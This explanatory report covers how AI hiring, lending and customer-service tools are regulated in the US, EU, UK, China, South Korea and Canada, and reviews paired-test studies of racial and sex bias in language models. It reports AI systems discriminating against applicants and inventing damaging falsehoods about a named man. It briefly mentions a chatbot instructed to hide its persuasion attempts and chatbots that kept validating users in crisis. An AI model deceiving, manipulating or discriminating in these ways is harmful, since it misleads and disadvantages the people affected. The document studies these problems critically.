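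If she gets a review, a good reviewer may see that she deserved an interview, but that could be 75 days after the rejection, since the employer has 30 days to write to her and 45 to finish the review. The August draft would put the rejection on hold "where possible", but many employers would have filled the job by then. The reviewer also sees only her file. To notice the bias, someone would have to compare many applicants' scores or rerun her résumé with a different graduation date, and the law does not require either.

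### The case for and against the change

The law firm Davis Polk, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026), notes that the new law leaves out many of the old one's most controversial elements. A duty to avoid unequal results is hard to meet when nobody has defined how much inequality is too much, and the Justice Department's argument shows that a company could also face a legal challenge for correcting unequal results. Notice and review requirements mostly avoid that problem because they do not specify what a model should produce. The FTC nevertheless claims that federal law could override even the revised act. Discrimination also remains illegal, and three consumer and child-safety groups, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026), point out that Colorado's existing laws still bind developers and deployers.

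The same groups think the new law is too easy to avoid. EPIC (2026) wrote in July that the act has loopholes that the rules should close. After the October draft, EPIC said deployers could still use several provisions to escape responsibility. The independent review rule supports that view, because the employer holds nearly all the evidence about what its recruiter was thinking.

Businesses object that the rules are still too broad. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool for her own reasons. That is true, but the employer can keep a record of those reasons, while a rejected applicant cannot prove what they were. His objection to naming every source of data is stronger, because an employer may buy information from a broker that bought it from others, and the draft presumes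 that the employer knows about each of them. He also wants at least 12 months to comply after the state publishes its final rules. The state has instead said that it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but this would not protect a company if the attorney general changed his mind.

The main loss is the duty to check for bias. Individual rights can correct a wrong fact or help a strong candidate who was wrongly rejected, but the model in the bookkeeper's case could mark down thousands of older applicants even if every employer followed the new law.

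### New York City's yearly audit

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The summary must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. For example, if 60% of men and 45% of women score above it, the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75.

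Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool and tell them which qualifications it will assess. Candidates can ask what data it collects. The law does not require employers to explain a rejection or offer human review. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

An audit could reveal a pattern that no rejected applicant would see, but the city's law would not help the bookkeeper because it does not require auditors to check for age or disability bias. It also does not cover loans or housing. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued under ordinary discrimination law could use that figure as evidence. The audits and published ratios depend on employers admitting that the law applies to them, which many have not done.

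### California's two sets of rules

California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing ban on discrimination to any automated system that makes or helps make decisions about jobs. The rules do not require an audit, but when an applicant sues, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results, so an employer that never tested has a weaker defence. The rules cover age and disability, treat some vendors as the employer's agents, and require employers to keep the system's data for four years. Those records would give the bookkeeper a better chance of proving her case than a letter about her own score, but she would first have to suspect bias and sue.

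California's privacy rules resemble Colorado's new law and take effect for automated decisions on the same day, according to *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The rules cover jobs, loans and housing, but only at businesses that have yearly revenue of about $28 million or more or deal in large amounts of personal data. These businesses must explain the tool before they use it, and must either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. They need not offer either for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job. This exception applies only if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate, so it would be risky for an employer to claim it without testing the tool.

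California's privacy rules apply only if the tool replaces human judgment or nearly does. They don't cover a business if a person understands the tool's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Colorado's law is broader because a tool need only influence the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, wants Colorado to move closer to California by presuming that the law doesn't cover general-purpose tools whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision.

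### When a recruiter just asks a chatbot

Many recruiters can paste résumés into an ordinary chatbot instead of using special software. Whether a law applies depends on what they ask the chatbot for and how they use its answer.

| Law | Asks for summaries, reads every résumé | Asks for a ranking, reads every résumé | Interviews the chatbot's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from 2027 | Outside | Covered if the choice matches the ranking, unless the employer proves independent review | Covered, unless the exclusion for chatbots applies |
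| New York City | Outside | Outside, unless the ranking outweighs every other factor or overrules the recruiter | Covered |
| California privacy rules | Outside | Outside, if the recruiter understands the ranking and can reject it | Covered, if the business is large enough |
| California employment rules | Possibly covered | Covered | Covered |

Colorado's law excludes a chatbot only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. The law refers to the intention of "a person", and a recruiter who asks for the five best candidates plainly intends to use the chatbot for hiring. This weakens an employer's argument that the chatbot's maker never intended it for that purpose. Terms that merely require human review of consequential decisions may not be strict enough for the exclusion.

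The freedom to use summaries leaves a significant gap in these laws. A model can change a recruiter's mind without producing a score, for example by leaving out an older applicant's recent training or by describing a woman as "supportive" where it would call a man "a leader". Colorado excludes tools that only summarise, and New York's auditors would have no scores to compare. The employer may not know that a recruiter used a chatbot, and so would not post a notice or keep the conversation.

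## What have regulators outside the United States asked for?

Under the European Union's AI Act, an employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can take on the legal duties of a company that sells hiring software, including checking for bias. The Act is a 2024 regulation that applies in all 27 member states. Colorado takes nearly the opposite approach, exempting some chatbots from its hiring rules if their terms forbid using them for hiring. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for hiring tools until December 2027, so people harmed by a model's inaccurate or misleading output still rely mostly on older laws about discrimination, personal data and consumer sales.

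### Bias and accuracy in high-risk systems

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting CVs and scoring people for credit among them. The provider of such a system must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must represent the people the system will be used on. Suppose a credit model was trained on 100,000 past loans, of which only 500 went to recent immigrants. The provider would have to identify that gap and address it, perhaps by collecting more records.

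A lender cannot compare approval rates by ethnicity unless it knows its applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. The original EU AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), recent amendments extend the legal basis for this processing.

High-risk systems must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider has to state in the instructions. The act sets no minimum. A provider might state that its tool agrees with expert recruiters on 85% of applications. If one applicant in six belongs to a minority group, the tool could have that average while agreeing with the recruiters on 90% of applications from the majority and 60% of those from the minority.

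Technical standards should eventually make these duties more precise, and a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers of hiring and credit tools will generally assess their own compliance, with no outside auditor.

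The missing standards are one reason the EU passed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before those rules would have applied. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for hiring, credit and other stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only gave the EU more time. Companies still do not know what the standards will require, and people rejected for jobs or credit have to wait 16 months longer for protection.

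Applicants have some protection in the meantime. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone and usually gives people a right to human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

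### Telling people about the machine, and the ban on manipulation

Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the omnibus did not postpone this duty. Disclosure helps people who might mistake a chatbot for a human, but it would not have helped Jake Moffatt, who needed a correct answer about bereavement fares.

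Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the deadlines as August 2, 2026, for new systems and December 2, 2026, for those already on the market. Because the mark identifies only the origin of a text, a correct answer about refunds and an invented one would carry the same mark.

The act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a choice the person would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The chatbot that Salvi and colleagues told to hide its attempts to persuade probably meets the first two conditions, but buying the wrong e-book is unlikely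 to count as significant harm. A chatbot that used the same methods to sell ruinous loans would be much more likely to violate the ban. US deception law does not require significant harm.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties of their own since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Every developer must give businesses that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. EPIC asked the FTC for something similar on behalf of OpenAI's business customers.

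Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, large-scale risks that arise from those models' capabilities. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would, as European Parliament Research points out. The Commission has not yet asked for standards on these models.

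Signatories to the code must always assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Drafts from late 2024 had large-scale discrimination on the main list, but the final code mentions it only among the matters a company should consider when it looks for further systemic risks. A developer could therefore conclude that its model's bias is not a systemic risk and do no more about it under the code.

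The argument for leaving discrimination out is that small, old models discriminate too, so the risk does not come from advanced capabilities. But when thousands of employers use hiring tools built on one leading model, they may all reject the same applicants, and each employer sees only its own small part of the pattern. The developer is better placed to find such a bias.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may partly fill the gap. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now faces additional obligations under the act. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and pay for a yearly independent audit.

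### False statements about people

The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. Personal data includes any information relating to an identifiable person, true or false. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, explains that a model's false statement may count as personal data depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a crime story and the murderer happens to share a neighbour's name, the neighbour probably has no claim. He has a much stronger claim if the user asks who he is and the model answers that he is a murderer.

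Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority, asking it to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, and to fine the company.

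The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that noyb released a screenshot of the accusation but not the whole conversation, and Holmen had asked ChatGPT about his brother earlier in the same chat. The site could not reproduce the answer. noyb maintains that other users could get the same answer but has not published proof. ChatGPT now searches the web when people ask about a person, and its answers no longer include the accusation against Holmen.

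noyb's first complaint, which it filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a less dramatic error, a public figure's wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could block the date in certain answers but could not correct it. noyb objects that the false date would remain inside the system, and that a company cannot escape the duty of accuracy by warning users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

The dispute is partly about what a model contains. OpenAI told Italian regulators that its model is not a database, so there may be no entry for a person's birthday that an engineer could change. The company can train the model further or filter its answers, but a broad filter may also remove true information about the person. A regulator could accept a filter as a "reasonable step", or it could decide that a company should not release a product it cannot correct. No European authority appears to have chosen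 between these positions yet.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, partly because the chatbot gave false information about people. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million (Garante Privacy, 2024). *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) calculates the fine as 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023.

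The Garante fined OpenAI for failing to report a data breach, identify a legal basis for its training, inform people properly, check users' ages and run a public information campaign. The fine did not cover false answers, although these had concerned the authority early on. The Garante treated them as a continuing problem and passed that part of the case to Ireland, where OpenAI had set up its European base. It also endorsed a European task force's view that warnings about unreliable answers help users but do not release OpenAI from the duty of accuracy.

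OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its European base leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator took on that role for OpenAI in February 2024, nine months before the Garante issued its fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the handover, but the court held that it should have handed over every case it had not yet decided. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) stresses that the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

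The Irish authority has also led the Holmen case since mid-2025, according to noyb, and was still handling it in October 2026. Italy got more from briefly restricting ChatGPT than from its fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) observes that the annulled fine was Europe's only final decision about ChatGPT's launch, but credits the temporary ban with getting OpenAI, within weeks, to publish a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduce age checks.

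Even a strong ruling from Ireland would not solve most customers' problems, because the GDPR covers only information about people. A business like Wolf River Electric could not use it against a false claim about a lawsuit, and it would not apply when a chatbot misstates a shop's refund policy.

### What consumer groups want and what UK firms owe

Those cases fall under consumer law. BEUC, which represents consumer groups across Europe, called for an investigation of ChatGPT in March 2023, citing a complaint that CAIDP filed with the FTC the same day. That June it joined the Norwegian Consumer Council in urging safety, consumer and data-protection authorities to investigate generative AI under existing laws. It warned that the AI Act would take years to protect anyone, and it was right about high-risk systems, whose rules have been delayed to December 2027. EU consumer law already bans statements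 and omissions that are likely to mislead an average customer into a purchase or similar decision, so BEUC was mainly asking for enforcement.

BEUC has also asked for compensation to be made easier to get, with companies bearing the burden of proof when an AI system harms someone, because a customer cannot inspect the model. The European Commission proposed a weaker directive in 2022, under which courts would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A revised directive on defective products, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, covers software. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost refund or for discrimination alone.

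Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has dealt with misleading chatbots more directly. In guidance published on March 9, 2026, it told businesses that they are as responsible for AI agents (programs that can act for them as well as answer questions) as they are for human staff. Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own words would fail under that approach. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding, but the consumer law behind it is.

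Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a business broke consumer law, order it to compensate customers and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, explains that these powers cover what AI agents do and that businesses should design and train their agents to comply. The CMA can therefore act on many small losses that few customers would sue over, such as lost refunds if a shop's agent tells 10,000 customers that they have 14 days to return goods when they have 30.

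The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks and insurers, applies its general Consumer Duty instead of writing separate rules for AI. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, communicate in a way customers understand, and check whether some groups of customers get worse results than others. If a bank's chatbot accepted the false £25,000 ISA allowance from the Which? test, the bank would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A customer who lost money could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation without a court case. But the duty applies only to firms the FCA supervises, so a saver who asked ChatGPT directly would not have this protection.

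The rules for agents may still change. The law firm TLT reports that the CMA, the FCA and two other British regulators asked for views on agents in late 2025.

### China, South Korea and Canada

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate the answers that AI services give the public. Providers must work to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation, health and other traits, and to make answers more accurate and reliable. An early draft would have required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer could have guaranteed.

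A 2024 technical document, on which China later based a national standard, turns these duties into a test. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must check its model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that deserve an answer, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

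This is far more specific than the AI Act's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy, but a single pass mark covers very different faults. If 200 of the 1,000 questions concerned discrimination, a model could fail half of them and still pass, as long as all its other answers were acceptable. The test also covers political content the government forbids, so a truthful answer on a censored subject could lower the score.

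In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that under Chinese law, a company is liable for its chatbot's false answers only if the company was at fault. A user had sued after a chatbot gave wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court ruled that the promise did not bind the company and found no fault, partly because the company had warned users about errors. Air Canada lost a similar argument, but its chatbot had misstated the airline's own rules, which the airline could easily have checked.

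South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI and must label its output. For "high-impact" uses, including hiring and loan decisions, they must manage risks, provide human oversight and, as far as technically possible, explain the main criteria behind a result. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large company could pay this fine more easily than it could test a model, so the act depends heavily on companies being willing to cooperate.

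Canada has no general AI law. A bill that would have made companies reduce bias in high-impact systems lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Federal departments must test automated decision systems for bias and publish an assessment of their effects, but these rules do not apply to private employers or banks. Quebec gives people the right to learn the reasons for a fully automated decision and to put their case to a human. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with 25 or more staff to disclose in job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants.

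British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026 over a mass shooting. The province accuses the company of failing to warn police about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). It wants damages and changes to how OpenAI handles threats of violence (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

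The suit disputes OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT was safe and alleges that the chatbot kept validating users in crisis, much as the American states do. It does not concern discrimination or wrong answers to customers. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss related claims by victims and their families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

The main duties outside the United States differ most in the evidence they demand:

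| Jurisdiction | Duty | Who bears it | Evidence it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | Check high-risk systems for bias and make them suitably accurate | Mainly the provider | Records of data checks, stated accuracy and usually a self-assessment |
| EU, since August 2026 | Tell people they are dealing with a machine | The chatbot's provider | A clear notice, unless the fact is obvious |
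| EU, since August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Developers of the most capable models | Model tests and risk reports, but not necessarily on discrimination |
| EU, under the GDPR | Keep personal data accurate | The company that controls the data | Proof of reasonable steps to prevent and correct errors |
| UK, consumer law | Do not mislead customers | The business using the agent | No set test; the CMA can examine what customers were told |
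| UK, financial services | Avoid foreseeable harm | Firms the FCA supervises | Monitoring of results for different groups of customers |
| China | Prevent discrimination and improve accuracy | Providers of public services | At least 90% acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 or more |
| South Korea | Disclose AI use; manage risks and explain high-impact results | AI developers and businesses offering AI services | Notices, risk-management records and explanations where feasible |
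| Canada, federal government | Test automated decisions for bias | Federal departments | Test results and a published impact assessment |
| Quebec | Explain fully automated decisions | Organisations that make them | Reasons and main factors, on request |

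## How is a language model tested for bias, and what do the tests find?

Many of the safeguards regulators want depend on finding out whether a model treats groups differently. Researchers usually do this with a paired test, in which they give a model two inputs that differ in only one trait, such as the name on a résumé, and compare the outputs. In hiring tests, some earlier models favoured White and male applicants, but most newer ones slightly favour Black and female applicants or show no clear difference. However, models that favour women for a job may still suggest paying them less, and some small models reject many more loan applications from minority neighbourhoods.

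### How a paired test works

Economists developed the method to study human employers. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, using names that Americans tend to associate with either Black or White people. Résumés with White names drew 50% more calls. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that Black names lowered the response rate by 2.1 percentage points. Qualifications could not explain either gap, because the researchers chose the name on each résumé.

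In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used the design of the later experiment to test how 14 language models decide whether to invite an applicant to a phone interview. The researchers took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only the names differed. The researchers gave each model one profile at a time and told it to answer "yes" or "no" as a hiring manager would. They set each model to give its most probable answer, which limits random variation. They used many names and jobs because a single name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as race.

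OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The difference of 510 pairs amounts to an advantage of 2.12 percentage points for White names. If names had made no difference, chance would almost never have divided the 1,396 pairs with different answers this unevenly.

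### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Testers compare selection rates, the share of each group that the model picks, to see what such a difference means for applicants. Suppose a model shortlists 60 of 200 résumés when they carry men's names, but only 42 when the same résumés carry women's names. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.70.

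Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact by race, sex or ethnic group. The model in the example fails this test, but would pass if it shortlisted 48 of the résumés under women's names (24%). It would still reject at least 12 résumés that it accepted under men's names.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of three percentage points gives a ratio of 0.94 if the model picks 50% of one group and 47% of the other, but 0.70 if it picks 10% and 7%. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a gap of about three points gave a ratio of roughly 0.67 because employers called back few applicants of either race.

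The four-fifths rule may not last. It comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the government's personnel office dropped them from its own hiring regulations on July 31, with limited practical effect on private employers. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also planned to rescind parts of them and projected final action for November. But a federal statute separately bans disparate impact in hiring, and New York City still requires employers to publish impact ratios, so testers have reason to keep calculating them.

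### How the results of hiring tests have changed

The best-known early result came from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. The models ranked résumés by similarity to a job description and did not answer questions about them. The tests used 120 names, 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Résumés with white-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests, and those with women's names did so in only 11.1%.

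The 85.1% shows how often the models favoured White names, but not by how much. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data, comparing Black and White men among the 50 candidates that one of the models ranked highest for each job. They always divided the lower selection rate by the higher one to get an impact ratio, which averaged 0.763 and was below 0.8 in 55% of screenings. These figures may overstate the bias, because a chance difference in either direction pushes the ratio below 1. If coin tosses had decided the race of the 50 people, the ratio would have fallen below 0.8 in about 48% of screenings, so the size of the bias in 2024 is much less certain than its direction.

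Most newer chat models show the opposite bias. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference. The two smallest gaps could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

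The change is clearest in three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear preference. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' post-training first pushed models too far in the opposite direction and later brought them closer to neutral, but they did not test this. GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model in the study, so the evidence about that generation is weak. The evidence on newer models is stronger because they came from eight companies.

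### Women may get the job but lower pay

A model can favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 120 résumés with names or pronouns that indicated sex. They asked the models how qualified each applicant was, whether to hire the person and how much to pay. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet five of the seven offered women less pay. The gap was under three cents in the dollar across all industries, but it reached 11 cents for consulting jobs in one model. The paper comes from a 2024 thesis, and companies have since replaced these models.

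A larger study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found a pay gap in somewhat newer models too. The researchers wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men's versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899 a year.

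Some of this gap came from the descriptions rather than the applicant's sex. The men's versions used phrases such as "technical lead", while the women's used phrases such as "people manager". To separate the two effects, the researchers swapped the descriptions between men and women on 300 of the résumés and tested four models in both roles. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. People often describe equally skilled men and women in different words, so a model that rewards the wording can widen the pay gap, even though a recruiter might reasonably treat "technical lead" as evidence of experience.

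New York City's audits would miss this problem because they compare who gets through a screening, not the salaries offered. An employer that uses a model both to screen applicants and to set salaries needs to test both uses.

### How the wording of a job advertisement changes the bias

A model can treat the same applicant differently depending on how an employer describes the job. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models whose weights anyone can download. Each model rated how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate, from 1 to 10.

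To test for sex bias, the researchers wrote 20 job advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and another 20 with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women's average score was 6.72 for the competitive advertisements and 7.53 for the collaborative ones. Men's scores were 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sets of advertisements also had different job titles, but women's scores still differed by 0.69 points when the models saw only the descriptions.

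To test for racial bias, the researchers wrote two versions of 20 job advertisements, keeping the job titles the same. One version welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". Scores for Black candidates fell from 8.45 with the welcoming version to 6.25 with the other, and scores for White candidates fell from 7.16 to 6.16.

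Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger fall for Black candidates as a penalty, and an employer who changed the wording this way would hurt them more. But although the "cultural fit" wording removed nearly all of Black candidates' advantage, White candidates had the lowest average score under both versions. A test that used only one kind of advertisement would have been misleading about either the model or the employer, so employers that screen with a model should test it on their own advertisements.

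### Loans, rented homes and advice

Lending tests have found some of the largest gaps. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from US neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They copied each one, replacing only the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income in the same metropolitan area. They gave both versions to four small open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rejected 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York but 34.0% of the copies. Across all five states in the study, the model's average gap was 12 percentage points.

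Mistral 7B showed almost no gap in its decisions but gave different reasons for them. When it rejected both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the originals and only 7.7% of the copies. An applicant can't tell from "other" whether to correct a mistake or save for a larger deposit. Regulators who compared only approval rates would miss this difference in reasons.

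These gaps may be larger than a bank's customers would face. The models didn't receive credit scores or savings, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood, and the application stated the percentage of minority residents there. The researchers didn't test the larger models that a bank would be more likely to use. When *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on applications that included credit scores and varied the applicant's name, the model approved 27.27% of applications under White names and 27.13% under Black names. The decision changed in only 22 of 1,500 pairs.

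A lender can also disadvantage someone by approving a loan at a higher interest rate. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found in tests that Black applicants with credit scores below 600 generally received higher rates than otherwise identical White applicants. Above 650, the rates were similar. But answers about whether to approve the loan showed more confidence in Black applicants with low scores than in White ones. This resembles the results for women, who were more likely to get a job but at lower pay.

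Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate applicants for a loan, a job interview and a rented flat on a scale from 0 to 100. The applications stated each person's race and sex directly. Black applicants scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than White applicants, and women scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than men. White men without degrees had the lowest average score in all three settings, about three to four points below Black women with degrees.

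Much of that gap reflects education, not race or sex. In hiring, where the total gap was 3.7 points, a degree alone added 2.1. An employer may lawfully prefer graduates if the job calls for a degree. The average hiring score was about 95, so most employers would probably have interviewed nearly everyone. Differences this small matter mainly when many applicants compete for a few places.

Biased advice from a chatbot can harm people even when no company is using AI to judge them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research across 42 kinds of request in which names associated with women and racial minorities led to less favourable advice, with the worst results for Black women. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison that found the strongest bias in salary negotiation advice and almost none in answers to standard test questions. A woman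 who follows such advice may ask for too low a salary.

Another study that Keita and colleagues cite found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Keeping their names private would not protect these people from the bias, because the way they ordinarily write can trigger it.

### Why the studies disagree

Some well-designed tests find almost no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on decisions about hiring, lending and emergency patients, changing only the names. They made 40,726 requests and planned 36 comparisons between groups. One or two of those comparisons would normally look significant by chance, and once the researchers allowed for this, none showed a clear difference.

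This result is more consistent with the other hiring tests than it may seem. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants on a five-point scale. Most newer models show a gap in the same direction, but this one was too small for the test to distinguish from chance. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs for each model, so they could detect gaps of less than one percentage point. Two researchers can therefore report "bias" and "no bias" even when their models behave similarly.

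Other disagreements are about which group does better, and the way a test signals race may explain some of them:

| Study | Signal of race | What the model decides | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, newer models | Name | Whether to interview | Black applicants slightly, or neither group |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Ratings, decisions and rankings | Neither group clearly |
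| *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* | Name | Whether to grant a mortgage | Neither group |
| Chupilkin | Stated race | Ratings for loans, jobs and homes | Black applicants |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Stated race | How strongly to recommend a job | Non-White candidates |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood | Whether to grant a mortgage | Mostly White neighbourhoods, in three of four models |

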